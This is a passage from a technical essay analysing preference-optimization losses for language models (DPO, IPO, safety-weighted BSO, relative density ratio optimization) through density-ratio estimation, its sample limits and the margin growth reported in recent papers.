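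On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 74.2 with DPO, 78.9 with TBPO-Q and 79.2 with TBPO-A. Training with TBPO took 41% to 54% longer than with DPO.

Setting the correction factor to 1 lowered the Llama average to 68.4. This is the paper's best evidence for the ratio derivation, since the factor should matter if the derivation is right. But the simplified method still beat DPO by 2.1 points, so about half of the gain came from working token by token with the KLIEP loss. Training the same token-level ratios with a logistic loss would separate the effect of working token by token from the effect of the KLIEP loss, but the paper doesn't include that run.

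The step from tokens to whole responses is also questionable. *TokenRatio* defines the probability that one response beats another as the product of the token probabilities. If the winner's token is preferred with probability 0.7 at each of two positions, the winner beats the loser with probability 0.49, and the loser beats the winner with probability 0.09. These should add up to 1, not 0.58, and the shortfall grows with response length. The per-token ratios may still be useful for training, but they don't combine into a valid model of annotators' comparisons.

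### Adding safety labels

Annotators sometimes prefer a helpful answer that is also dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues handle this by subtracting a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. The model's ratio for a pair becomes

$$R = e^{-\text{margin}}\; e^{-C(s_w - s_l)}$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are 1 if the winner or loser is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Any Bregman loss can then fit this ratio, a family they call Bregman safety optimization (BSO). With the logistic function, it reproduces the loss that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, had proposed earlier.

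A large $C$ makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues edit the data first. If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, they swap the labels. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. They trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and compared BSO with ordinary fine-tuning, SafeDPO, and two multi-stage methods, Safe RLHF and SACPO. One automatic scorer rated helpfulness and another rated harm on about 3,000 test prompts. In their charts, BSO did better than all four baselines on both measures for both models. A separate evaluation of the Llama model, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, also ranked BSO first.

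This comparison tests the weighting more than the theory. After the editing, the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the true ratio for these pairs is zero. Every loss in the family then has the same target, which gives the unsafe response zero probability, and $C$ affects only the weights.

Those weights are extreme at Nguyen and colleagues' best settings for the Qwen model, $C = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. At the start of training the margin is zero, so a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser has $R = e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$. Its weight is nearly 1 with SafeDPO's logistic loss and about $10^{15}$ with the scaled power divergence. A pair of two safe responses has a weight of 0.5. The published formula therefore implies that, even with gradient clipping, the mixed pairs determine almost all of the update's direction. BSO's advantage may come from an implicit schedule that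 trains on safety first and helpfulness later.

The results were sensitive to both $C$ and $\lambda$. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of $C$ from 5 to 50. Small values barely improved safety, and values of 40 and above reduced helpfulness without making answers safer. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.6 or 1.0 sharply reduced both helpfulness and safety.

### Alignment losses as estimates of a divergence

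The minimum of a ratio loss also depends on how much $p^+$ and $p^-$ differ. In the three-response example, DDRO's loss was 1.386 when the estimated ratio was 1 everywhere and 0.990 at its minimum. The difference, 0.396, is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p^+$ and $p^-$, which measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart. If good and bad responses had the same distribution, no ratio could bring the loss below 1.386.

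Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, interpret alignment methods in general as divergence estimators. In their analysis, the loss of binary classifier optimization (BCO), a pointwise method, estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, KTO's loss estimates the total variation distance, and DPO's loss estimates a divergence specific to DPO. They then construct a new method, KLDO, from the KL divergence.

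A follow-up, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, gives a general formula. With the implicit reward $r$, its KL version is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[e^{\,r-1}\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r = 1 + \log w$, and substituting it back gives a minimum of $-\mathrm{KL}(p^+\|p^-)$. Up to a constant, the loss is the KLIEP loss for the ratio $e^{r-1}$. This result holds only if $r$ can take any value, but an implicit reward is constrained because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, reaching the minimum would require probabilities that sum to 6.7. An adjustable constant for each prompt would solve this.

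Estimating a divergence doesn't always require estimating the ratio. The total variation distance is half the sum of $|p^+ - p^-|$, so it depends only on which responses have $w$ above 1 and their total probability under $p^+$ and $p^-$. A method that targets it can correctly identify every response that is better than average without giving any information about how much better each one is. On this account, KTO classifies responses but doesn't estimate the ratio. Estimates of the KL divergence have different problems with finite samples.

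In a base model, the internal representations of safe and harmful prompts overlap. After alignment they form separate clusters, as Haldar and colleagues illustrate with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. They developed a measure of the distance between the clusters and found that every alignment method they tested increased it, by varying amounts. Models with a larger distance resisted attacks better, and the association was statistically significant.

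They also compared two kinds of training data. In ordinary preference data, both answers to a harmful prompt might comply, one less dangerously than the other. In compliance-refusal data, the good answer complies if the prompt is safe and refuses if it is harmful. Compliance-refusal data produced wider separation and safer models.

The divergence theory predicts this, but so does a simpler explanation. A model that has to comply with some prompts and refuse others must distinguish between them somewhere in its network, whichever loss it was trained with, even if it was fine-tuned only on the good answers. The effect of the data is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The evidence would be stronger if the width of the gap after training matched the size of the divergence in the dataset, with the loss held fixed. The link between separation and resistance to attacks is useful for monitoring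 either way, although a correlation across models doesn't establish that separation causes the resistance.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues extend the approach to tasks with numerical rewards, such as mathematics problems. They treat answers with above-average reward as good and below-average ones as bad, and report better results than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that also compares each answer with its group's average. No answer can be both above and below average, so the two distributions never overlap. The divergence is therefore always at its maximum, which is infinite for KL, however much the rewards differ. Their practical loss also multiplies each term by the reward's distance from the average, to speed up learning and match the gradient scale of standard methods. Since there is no finite ratio to estimate, the improvement over GRPO is evidence for this weighting.

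## Why large ratios are hard to estimate from few samples

Even a finite ratio can be impossible to estimate from the available data. Bad responses are so rare where $w$ is large that a dataset of ordinary size may contain none there.

### The variance of the ratio

The average of $w = p^+/p^-$ over bad responses is exactly 1, because multiplying $w$ by $p^-$ gives $p^+$, which sums to one. (Every good response must have some chance of occurring among the bad ones.) The variance around this average is

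$$\mathrm{Var}_{p^-}(w) = \sum_y p^-(y)\,\big(w(y)-1\big)^2 = \sum_y \frac{\big(p^+(y)-p^-(y)\big)^2}{p^-(y)}$$

Statisticians call the sum on the right the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions.

In the three-response example, the good distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the bad one is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6. Response A contributes $0.1 \times 5^2 = 2.5$ to the variance, B contributes nothing, and C contributes about 0.42. The total is about 2.9, and most of it comes from A, which makes up only a tenth of the bad responses.

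With 1,000 bad responses, the average of $w$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.9/1000}$, or 0.054, which is tolerable. KLIEP's loss contains the same average, but with the estimated ratio instead of the true one. LSIF's loss averages the square of the estimated ratio, which varies even more.

Now suppose that a response consists of ten such choices in a row, each independent of the others. Its $w$ is the product of ten ratios, and the variance becomes

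$$(1 + 2.917)^{10} - 1 \approx 850{,}000$$

With 1,000 bad responses, the standard error is now 29, for a quantity whose true value is 1. Reducing it back to 0.054 would take about 290 million responses.

A small sample doesn't reveal this. The typical bad response of ten choices has a $w$ of about 0.0001. The bad responses that bring the average up to 1 look like good ones. For example, a response with six A's, three B's and one C has a $w$ of 7,776. That combination makes up 11% of good responses but only about one in 73,000 bad ones. A sample of 1,000 bad responses would probably contain nothing like it, so the calculated average would be far below 1 and the sampled values of $w$ would show little spread.

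### Long responses, and where independence misleads

Small differences per token compound over a long response. If each token's density ratio has a variance of only 0.05 and these ratios are independent, the ratio for a 200-token response has a variance of about 17,000.

But tokens aren't independent, so the calculation can greatly overestimate the variance. A response that opens with a refusal mostly continues as a refusal, whether annotators liked it or not. If good and bad responses differ only in the first choice, and the rest follows from it in the same way in both groups, the variance stays at 2.9 however long the response is.

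Disagreement among annotators also limits the ratio. When half of the responses in a pool are good, Bayes' rule makes $w$ equal to the odds that an annotator approves the response. If every response has an approval rate between 5% and 95%, then $w$ is at most 19 and its variance is at most 18, regardless of response length. For the ten-choice example to describe a half-good pool, the odds that an annotator approves a response of ten A's would have to be 60 million to one.

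Independence is a better approximation when the good and bad responses come from different sources. If a strong model writes all the good responses and a weak one writes all the bad ones, the two sets may differ in nearly every sentence. The label then indicates which model wrote the response, and the density ratios can be enormous.

### The density chasm

Logistic regression has the same problem, even though it never averages $w$ directly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) showed this with a simple case in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They tried to estimate the ratio between two bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the estimate was still far off. Neither a wrong model nor a failed optimizer could explain the error, because the classifier had the correct mathematical form and a single adjustable number,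 which they set by grid search.

This happens because the classification is too easy. Of 10,000 samples from the broad curve, the one nearest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away, a hundred times the width of the narrow curve. A classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere in that empty space and label every sample correctly. But the ratio depends on how fast the probabilities change inside that space, where there is no data.

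The loss also does little to help estimate large ratios. Given equal numbers of samples from the numerator and denominator, a classifier that assigns a sample a 0.9999 probability of coming from the numerator implies a ratio of about 10,000, and one that assigns 0.999999 implies a ratio of about a million. On a sample from the numerator, their losses differ by only 0.0001.

Rhodes and colleagues call this failure the density chasm. In their experiments, it appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The threshold isn't sharp, since the two bell curves show the same failure at only 13.3 nats. Each equal reduction in error required exponentially more samples. Other common classification losses had the same problem, so replacing DPO's loss with another Bregman loss would probably not fix it.

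### What $N$ samples can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit that applies to every method. Suppose we know $p^+$ exactly but have only $N$ samples from $p^-$, and want a lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p^+\|p^-)$ that holds with high confidence for any distributions. Such a bound can't reliably exceed $\log N$.

The proof is short. Build a decoy distribution by giving a share $1/N$ of the probability to $p^+$ and leaving the rest to $p^-$:

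$$\tilde{q} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)p^- + \frac{1}{N}\,p^+$$

The decoy gives every response at least $1/N$ of its probability under $p^+$, so the ratio $p^+/\tilde{q}$ never exceeds $N$ and the KL divergence is at most $\log N$. The chance that none of $N$ draws from the decoy comes from the $p^+$ part is at least one in four. Such a sample is indistinguishable from one drawn from $p^-$. A method that is almost always right about the decoy must therefore return at most $\log N$ on nearly all samples from $p^-$ too.

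Certifying a divergence of 10 nats takes at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, samples, and 20 nats takes at least 485 million. The ten-choice example has a divergence of 9.0 nats, so it needs at least 7,776 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit when both distributions are known only from samples, which is closer to preference data. A common version of UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs, enough to certify at most about $\log 60{,}000 \approx 11$ nats.

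The theorem applies to guarantees that hold for all distributions, so using prior knowledge about the distributions can give better estimates. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee that fits separate probability models, calculates an entropy from each, and takes the difference. This resembles fine-tuning one language model on good responses and another on bad ones. Despite the drawbacks described earlier, fitting two models may be better than training a classifier when the distributions are very far apart, because pretraining can inform each model's probabilities where a classifier has no data.

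Either result may explain what happens in preference training, but this is an inference that hasn't been proved. If annotators disagree as much as assumed above, the true divergence is below 3 nats ($\log 19$), and there is no chasm between the two distributions. But this disagreement isn't visible in a typical preference dataset.

### Pairs that nobody contradicts

Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, so the correct margin is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the pair's only label favors A, the logistic loss is 0.22 at the correct margin, 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so minimizing the loss pushes the margin above its correct value.

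Averaged over new annotators, the loss is 0.50 at the correct margin and 2.0 for the overconfident model, which has a margin of 10. That is much worse than a model that treats every choice as a coin flip, which would have a loss of 0.69.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) uses this same 80% case to argue that DPO is prone to overfitting. An observed preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy gives B zero probability. This happens for every $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. The paper suggests that RLHF suffers less because developers regularize its reward model, which in practice underfits such preferences, while DPO has no separate reward model.

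The argument holds for the minimum of the loss on a fixed dataset if the model can fit each pair separately, but real networks share weights between pairs. If annotators preferred the longer response in 80% of otherwise similar pairs, and a network had learned only a preference for length, the loss would have a finite optimum because the other 20% of pairs contradict that preference. Once the network can distinguish individual pairs, the data become separable, so the network can predict every label and the loss has no finite optimum.

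### IPO's fixed target

To avoid infinite rewards, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes a response's average win rate minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference. A win rate can't exceed 1, whereas the log-odds that DPO fits can be infinite. For a dataset of pairs, IPO reduces to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

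Here $h$, referred to below as "the gap", is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$. Training raises the gap to $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$, and lowers it if it goes higher.

IPO's optimal policy also depends on a density ratio. When both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, a response's win rate is half of its good-over-reference ratio, so the policy that maximizes IPO's objective is

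$$p_{\text{IPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\frac{p^+(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

The ratio in the exponent lies between 0 and 2, so the exponent never exceeds $1/\tau$. IPO thus avoids extreme policies by estimating a bounded ratio, but its target isn't $p^+$, because the ratio is exponentiated.

When $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1 and the 80% pair has many labels, DPO's gap settles at 13.9 and IPO's at 3, the average of 5 and −5 weighted by the votes. With only one label, DPO's gap goes to plus infinity if the label is for A and minus infinity if it is for B, while IPO's goes to 5 or −5. IPO still fits the single vote as if every annotator would agree with it, but the resulting error is limited.

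Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one test, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave A nearly all the probability at every regularization strength, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularization was strong. In another test, with four responses and cyclic preferences, they report that DPO and IPO favored different responses at $\tau = 0.1$. This is surprising, because the exact minimum of each loss ranks responses by win rate if all pairs are equally common. The difference may come from sampling or incomplete training.

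*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which pushes too hard on close calls and too little on clear ones. This criticism is correct if the network fits each pair separately. But when labels conflict, directly or through similar pairs, the network averages their targets, so close calls get smaller gaps. A fixed target also treats responses of different lengths unequally. A gap of 5 is 0.25 per token for a pair that differs in 20 tokens and 0.025 for one that differs in 200.

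The gradient weights that Chen and colleagues list show another drawback of squared loss. DPO's weight never exceeds $\beta$, but IPO's is twice the distance from the target. If the target is 5, a pair with a gap of −5 gets a weight of 20, while a pair with a gap of 0 gets 10. A mislabeled pair therefore gets the most weight when the model confidently and correctly disagrees with its label.

### Measured margin growth

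Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. They prove that for a single pair under idealized continuous training, DPO's gap grows without bound, in proportion to the logarithm of training time, while IPO's approaches $1/(2\tau)$ exponentially fast. They also trained Qwen3-8B with small adapter matrices, using $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and $\tau = 0.1$ for IPO, and tracked the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, which differs from $h$ only by its starting value.

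| Data | Gap after DPO | Gap after IPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, at step 2,000 | 1540 | about 5 |
| Full MATH | 465 | about 0 |
| GSM8K | 257 | 8.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 160 | 1.1 |

On six more models from five families, DPO's gap reached 204 to 629, while IPO's stayed bounded. The size of DPO's gaps is hard to explain, because the idealized formula gives a gap of only about 30 after 2,000 units of time at $\beta = 0.1$. A gap of 1540 means a DPO margin of 154, or odds of $10^{67}$ to one that the annotator would choose the same way again.

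Xu and colleagues also flipped a share of the labels. In theory this gives DPO a finite optimum, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for a flipped share $\varepsilon$.

| Share of labels flipped | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap after DPO | 1041 | 114 | 97 | 64 |
| Theory with $\beta = 0.1$ | infinite | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Theory with $\beta$ divided by 4.4 | infinite | 130 | 97 | 61 |

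A few contradictions are enough to stop the runaway growth. The good fit in the last row depends on the factor of 4.4, which Xu and colleagues fitted to the run without flipped labels. They attribute the factor to interactions between training examples, but overfitting could also explain it. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the correct odds are at most 4:1, but a gap of 64 implies odds of about 600:1.

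The gap keeps growing for a very long time if training continues. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on only 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The average gap was 11.7 after one epoch (one pass through the data), 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. The preferred responses also became less likely, but more slowly than the dispreferred ones.

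Xu and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that a large gap often doesn't make a model worse. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, IPO scored below DPO for all three models they compared (64.2 against 65.1, 59.7 against 60.6, and 70.3 against 71.9). For the last two models, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. IPO ran at its default $\tau$, so tuning might have closed these small differences, but bounding the gap was not enough to produce a better model.

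A second test supports this. Label smoothing trains a model as if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the labels were wrong, which gives the loss a finite minimum. Xu and colleagues added it to SimPO and raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.2. The final gap fell from 1605 to 341, while accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, smoothing raised SimPO's IFEval score by an average of 1.1 points over the three models but lowered DPO's by 1.0. The gap measures how poorly the policy estimates the ratio, but it is a weak guide to the quality of the policy's outputs, which depends mostly on how responses rank and on what happens to responses outside the data.

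### Early stopping and averaging

The simplest defense against overfitting is to train briefly, as many developers already do. Takahashi and colleagues trained all their models for a single epoch. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so each gradient is on average the gradient of the true loss, which has its minimum at a finite ratio whenever annotators disagree. The argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues applies fully only once training repeats the same pairs, and they mention early stopping as a possible remedy. By contrast, *Rethinking DPO* shows outputs from a model trained for 100 epochs on a reduced version of UltraFeedback, with DPO plus ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The model had moved far from the reference, and its outputs were visibly overfitted.

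Early stopping makes it harder to say what $\beta$ does. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models training as effectively over when the gradient weight falls below a fixed tolerance. DPO's weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger gap before the weight fades but also scales down every update. The largest reachable gap is therefore at an intermediate $\beta$. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, four values of $\beta$ led to final KL divergences from the reference of 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 nats per token, with the peak at $\beta = 0.002$. If training had reached the optimum, the divergence should have kept rising as $\beta$ fell. In a short run, the final policy therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps, and it may never come close to the policy given by the formula $p_{\text{ref}}\,w^{1/\beta}$.

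Averaging helps if it brings in new information, as collecting several votes on each pair does. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three of them are unanimous 52% of the time, five 33% and ten 11%, and any split vote gives the pair a finite optimum. Extra votes help less when the preference is clear, because at 99% agreement ten annotators are still unanimous 90% of the time. Larger batches also help, but gradient noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. In the ten-choice example, a batch of 128 would leave the average ratio with a standard error of about 81. Averaging models trained on the same data removes the differences between runs, but if a kind of response is missing from the data, all the models lack it.

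### Splitting the ratio into steps

Rhodes and colleagues propose crossing the chasm in small steps. They construct intermediate distributions $p_1, \dots, p_{m-1}$ between $p_0 = p^+$ and $p_m = p^-$ and multiply the ratios of neighbors:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\times\frac{p_1}{p_2}\times\dots\times\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}$$

When the ratios are multiplied, the intermediate densities cancel, which is why the method is called telescoping. Each classifier compares two overlapping distributions that are hard to tell apart, so it has to learn their ratio to do well.

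The ten-choice example shows how much this can help. Among 1,000 good responses, about six consist of ten A's. Among 1,000 bad ones there will almost certainly be none, so counting whole responses can't give the ratio for ten A's. Suppose instead that we change a good response into a bad one by replacing one choice at a time. At each position, about 600 of the same good responses and 100 of the bad ones have an A, a ratio of about 6. Multiplying the ten estimated ratios gives about 60 million, with a typical error of a factor of 1.4.

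On the two bell curves, telescoping with 100 samples did better than a single classifier with 100,000. The classifiers had the correct mathematical form and part of the answer built in, so this result doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos. On harder problems, Rhodes and colleagues accurately estimated divergences of up to 80 nats between 320-dimensional distributions. The method also worked on discrete data (grids of alphabet characters) with a divergence of about 35 nats.

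For those grids, Rhodes and colleagues created the intermediate data by swapping positions, as in the ten-choice example. This is much less promising for text, because a response that begins with half of one answer and ends with half of another is often incoherent, and a classifier could detect the join without learning anything about quality. The intermediate distributions might then be further apart than the original two. They also leave open whether it matters that each classifier trains only on data from its own step, when the final product applies all of them to the same response. They saw no harm from this and suspect that sharing weights between the classifiers helps. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes several later alternatives, including classifiers that handle more than two distributions at once.

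A more natural chain for language models would be a series of successive policies. A developer could train for one round, make the result the new reference, collect new labels and repeat. The ratio of the last policy to the first is then the product of the ratios from each round, and no round has to move the policy far from its reference. This procedure is an analogy with telescoping, and the proofs and experiments on ratio estimation don't establish that it improves a language model. It also needs new labels in every round, which offline training is meant to avoid.

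Telescoping helps more when the two distributions are further apart. Rhodes and colleagues modeled images of handwritten digits by estimating their density ratio to a known noise distribution. When the noise was a simple Gaussian, telescoping reduced the average code length for an image from 1.99 to 1.35 bits per pixel. When the noise came from a neural network already fitted to the digits, the reduction was only from 1.10 to 1.09. A reference policy that already writes fluent answers is more like the fitted network than the Gaussian, so telescoping probably helps less in ordinary preference training than in the problems for which it was invented.

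## Bounding the ratio by comparing good outputs with a mixture

Telescoping reaches a large ratio in small steps. Another option is to estimate a different ratio that cannot become large. The good-over-bad ratio $w$ explodes where bad responses are rare, and mixing some good responses into the denominator prevents this:

$$r_t(y|x) = \frac{p^+(y|x)}{t\,p^+(y|x) + (1-t)\,p^-(y|x)}$$

This is the relative density ratio, the probability of a response among the good ones divided by its probability in a pool in which a fraction $t$ of the responses are good. Positive-unlabeled learning likewise compares known positives with a mixed pool. The term $(1-t)\,p^-$ is never negative, so the denominator is at least $t\,p^+$ and the ratio is at most $1/t$. Where $p^-$ is zero and $w$ is infinite, the relative ratio is $1/t$. If the mixture assumption holds, the pool is the output of the reference policy,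 and $r_t$ is the good-over-reference ratio $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$.

### What the bound costs

In the three-response example, response A makes up 60% of the good responses and 10% of the bad ones. With $t = 0.1$, it has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.15$ in the pool, so its relative ratio is $0.6/0.15 = 4$. The columns headed $w = 60$ and $w = 600$ add two hypothetical responses that are much more typical of good outputs than A is:

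| | A | B | C | $w = 60$ | $w = 600$ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good over bad, $w$ | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 60 | 600 | none |
| Relative ratio, $t = 0.5$ | 1.71 | 1 | 0.286 | 1.97 | 1.997 | 2 |
| Relative ratio, $t = 0.1$ | 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 8.70 | 9.85 | 10 |

With $t = 0.5$, the relative ratio is nearly the same for a response with $w = 60$ as for one with $w = 600$, and even A is close to the limit. A smaller $t$ raises the limit and separates high values of $w$ more clearly.

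In principle the relative ratio contains the same information as $w$, because each value of one corresponds to a single value of the other. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) proves that reducing every sample to its relative ratio preserves a family of divergences between the two distributions, including the KL divergence. But a small error in estimating the relative ratio can become a large error in $w$ when $w$ is large. With $t = 0.5$, underestimating the relative ratio by 1% and converting back turns a $w$ of 6 into 5.6 and a $w$ of 600 into 85. Overestimating it by 1% when $w$ is 600 gives a value above 2, which doesn't correspond to any $w$.

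### Smaller variance and faster convergence

In return, the variance can no longer explode. The average of $r_t$ over the pool is 1, as the average of $w$ over the bad responses was. The average of $r_t^2$ over the pool equals the average of $r_t$ over the good responses, which is at most $1/t$. So

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pool}}(r_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{t} - 1$$

With $t = 0.5$, the variance is at most 1, however long the responses are. In the ten-choice example, averaging $w$ over 1,000 bad responses gave a standard error of 29, while averaging $r_t$ over 1,000 responses from the pool gives a standard error of at most 0.032.

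The relative ratio and its original estimator come from Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*. They fit a function $g$ to the ratio by least squares, minimizing

$$\frac{t}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[g^2] + \frac{1-t}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^-}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}_{p^+}[g]$$

which is half the average squared error over the pool, apart from a constant. For the kernel models they used, the minimum has an exact formula. They also proved a convergence result for the estimated Pearson divergence, which is half the variance of the ratio. The leading error term shrinks with the square root of the sample size and is proportional to the largest value of the true ratio. That value can be infinite for $w$, but it is at most $1/t$ for the relative ratio.

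This result concerns the divergence, a single number that measures how different two distributions are, whereas preference optimization needs the ratio for each response. Yamada and colleagues also show that a more complex model does not increase the variance of their divergence estimate in large samples, if the model can represent the true ratio. They warn that this does not apply to the ratio, which can still overfit. Errors in the ratio cancel when the estimator averages them into a divergence, but a policy uses the ratio for each response without averaging.

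Their experiments show both sides of the trade-off. In one, they looked for outliers by estimating a density ratio from 100 samples of each kind. On one-dimensional data, the ordinary ratio did best, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random outlier above a random ordinary point) of 0.933, against 0.896 for a relative ratio with a mixing share of 0.95. On ten-dimensional data, the ordinary ratio scored 0.842 and the relative ratio 0.859. The relative ratio also did better in all nine comparisons on 256-pixel images of handwritten digits. But a share of 0.95 did poorly in some tests of whether two samples differ, because it flattened the ratio so much that different distributions looked alike.

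Raising $w$ to a power below 1 also shrinks large values, and statisticians have long done this when weighting training data, but it still requires estimating $w$ first. Yamada and colleagues compared the two approaches on recognizing people's activities from an iPod touch's motion sensor, using weights to adapt the classifier to a new user. Accuracy in distinguishing walking from cycling was 88.0% without weights, 85.4% with ordinary ratios, 86.7% with their square roots and 89.2% with relative ratios.

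Even with a bounded target, a neural network can still make mistakes where it has no data. When Xu, Wei and Ma used the same small network to estimate both ratios between pairs of bell curves, the relative ratio was more robust but still had large errors where samples were few. Their convergence theorem for the relative ratio doesn't have to assume an upper limit on the ratio, but it must still assume a lower one because the relative ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero.

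### Deriving the RDRO loss

Takahashi and colleagues' relative density ratio optimization (RDRO) applies this idea to language models. Under the mixture assumption, the true relative ratio is $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$. Replacing $p^+$ with the policy $p_\theta$ gives the model's ratio, $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, which DPO already computes. The two ratios are equal only if $p_\theta = p^+$.

The remaining step is to fit $\rho$ with a Bregman loss, and Takahashi and colleagues use the logistic one. It amounts to training a classifier to tell good responses from reference responses, with $\rho/(1+\rho)$ as the predicted probability of "good":

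$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log(1+1/\rho)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+\rho)\big]$$

The dataset contains good and bad responses, not a separate sample from the reference policy. But the mixture assumption allows the second average to be written as $t$ times the average over good responses plus $1-t$ times the average over bad ones. Collecting terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(1+t)\log(1+\rho) - \log\rho\big] + (1-t)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log(1+\rho)\big]$$

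This loss is finite for every policy that gives the responses some probability, whereas DDRO's original loss is undefined once a bad response's $\rho$ reaches $1/t$. The function $\log(1+\rho)$ is the softplus of $\log\rho$. DDRO's patch uses the same function, but here it follows from the derivation and leaves the minimum at $p^+$.

### When a good response stops being pushed up

Differentiating the loss with respect to $\log p_\theta$ gives the weight of each example in a training step:

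$$\text{upward push on a good response: } \frac{1-t\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \text{downward push on a bad response: } \frac{(1-t)\,\rho}{1+\rho}$$

For $t = 0.5$, the weights are:

| $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push on a good response | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Downward push on a bad response | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

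Training raises the probability of a good response less as the response becomes more likely, and stops raising it at $\rho = 1/t$. Beyond that point, the same example lowers the probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses has no such stopping point because each one keeps a weight of 1. No weight in the table exceeds 1, whereas a bad response at $\rho = 1.9$ had a weight of 19 under DDRO's original loss.

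For most responses, $\rho$ should settle below $1/t$, where the pushes from good and bad examples cancel. In the three-response example, it should settle at $\rho = 1.71$ for A. The downward weight there is 0.316, six times the upward weight of 0.053, but A is six times as common among the good responses as among the bad ones.

Gradient clipping shortens a batch's update only after extreme examples have set its direction, whereas RDRO limits each example's contribution before the gradients are summed. Clipping also doesn't account for whether a response is already likely enough, so it slows changes to the policy but doesn't set a point where they should stop. The two methods can be used together, and Takahashi and colleagues clipped the gradient norm at 1.0 in all their runs.

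The ratio is bounded above but not below. The loss on a bad response keeps falling as its probability goes to zero, so a network that memorizes its data would raise every good response to $1/t$ times its reference probability and push every bad one toward zero. The gap between them would grow without limit, as it does in DPO, but the growth should slow down much earlier. Once a bad response is 150 times less likely than under the reference, its weight is below 0.004, while DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still gives a pair with the same gap about three quarters of its initial weight.

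### Which constants leave the error bound

Takahashi and colleagues prove a bound for RDRO that resembles the one for DDRO:

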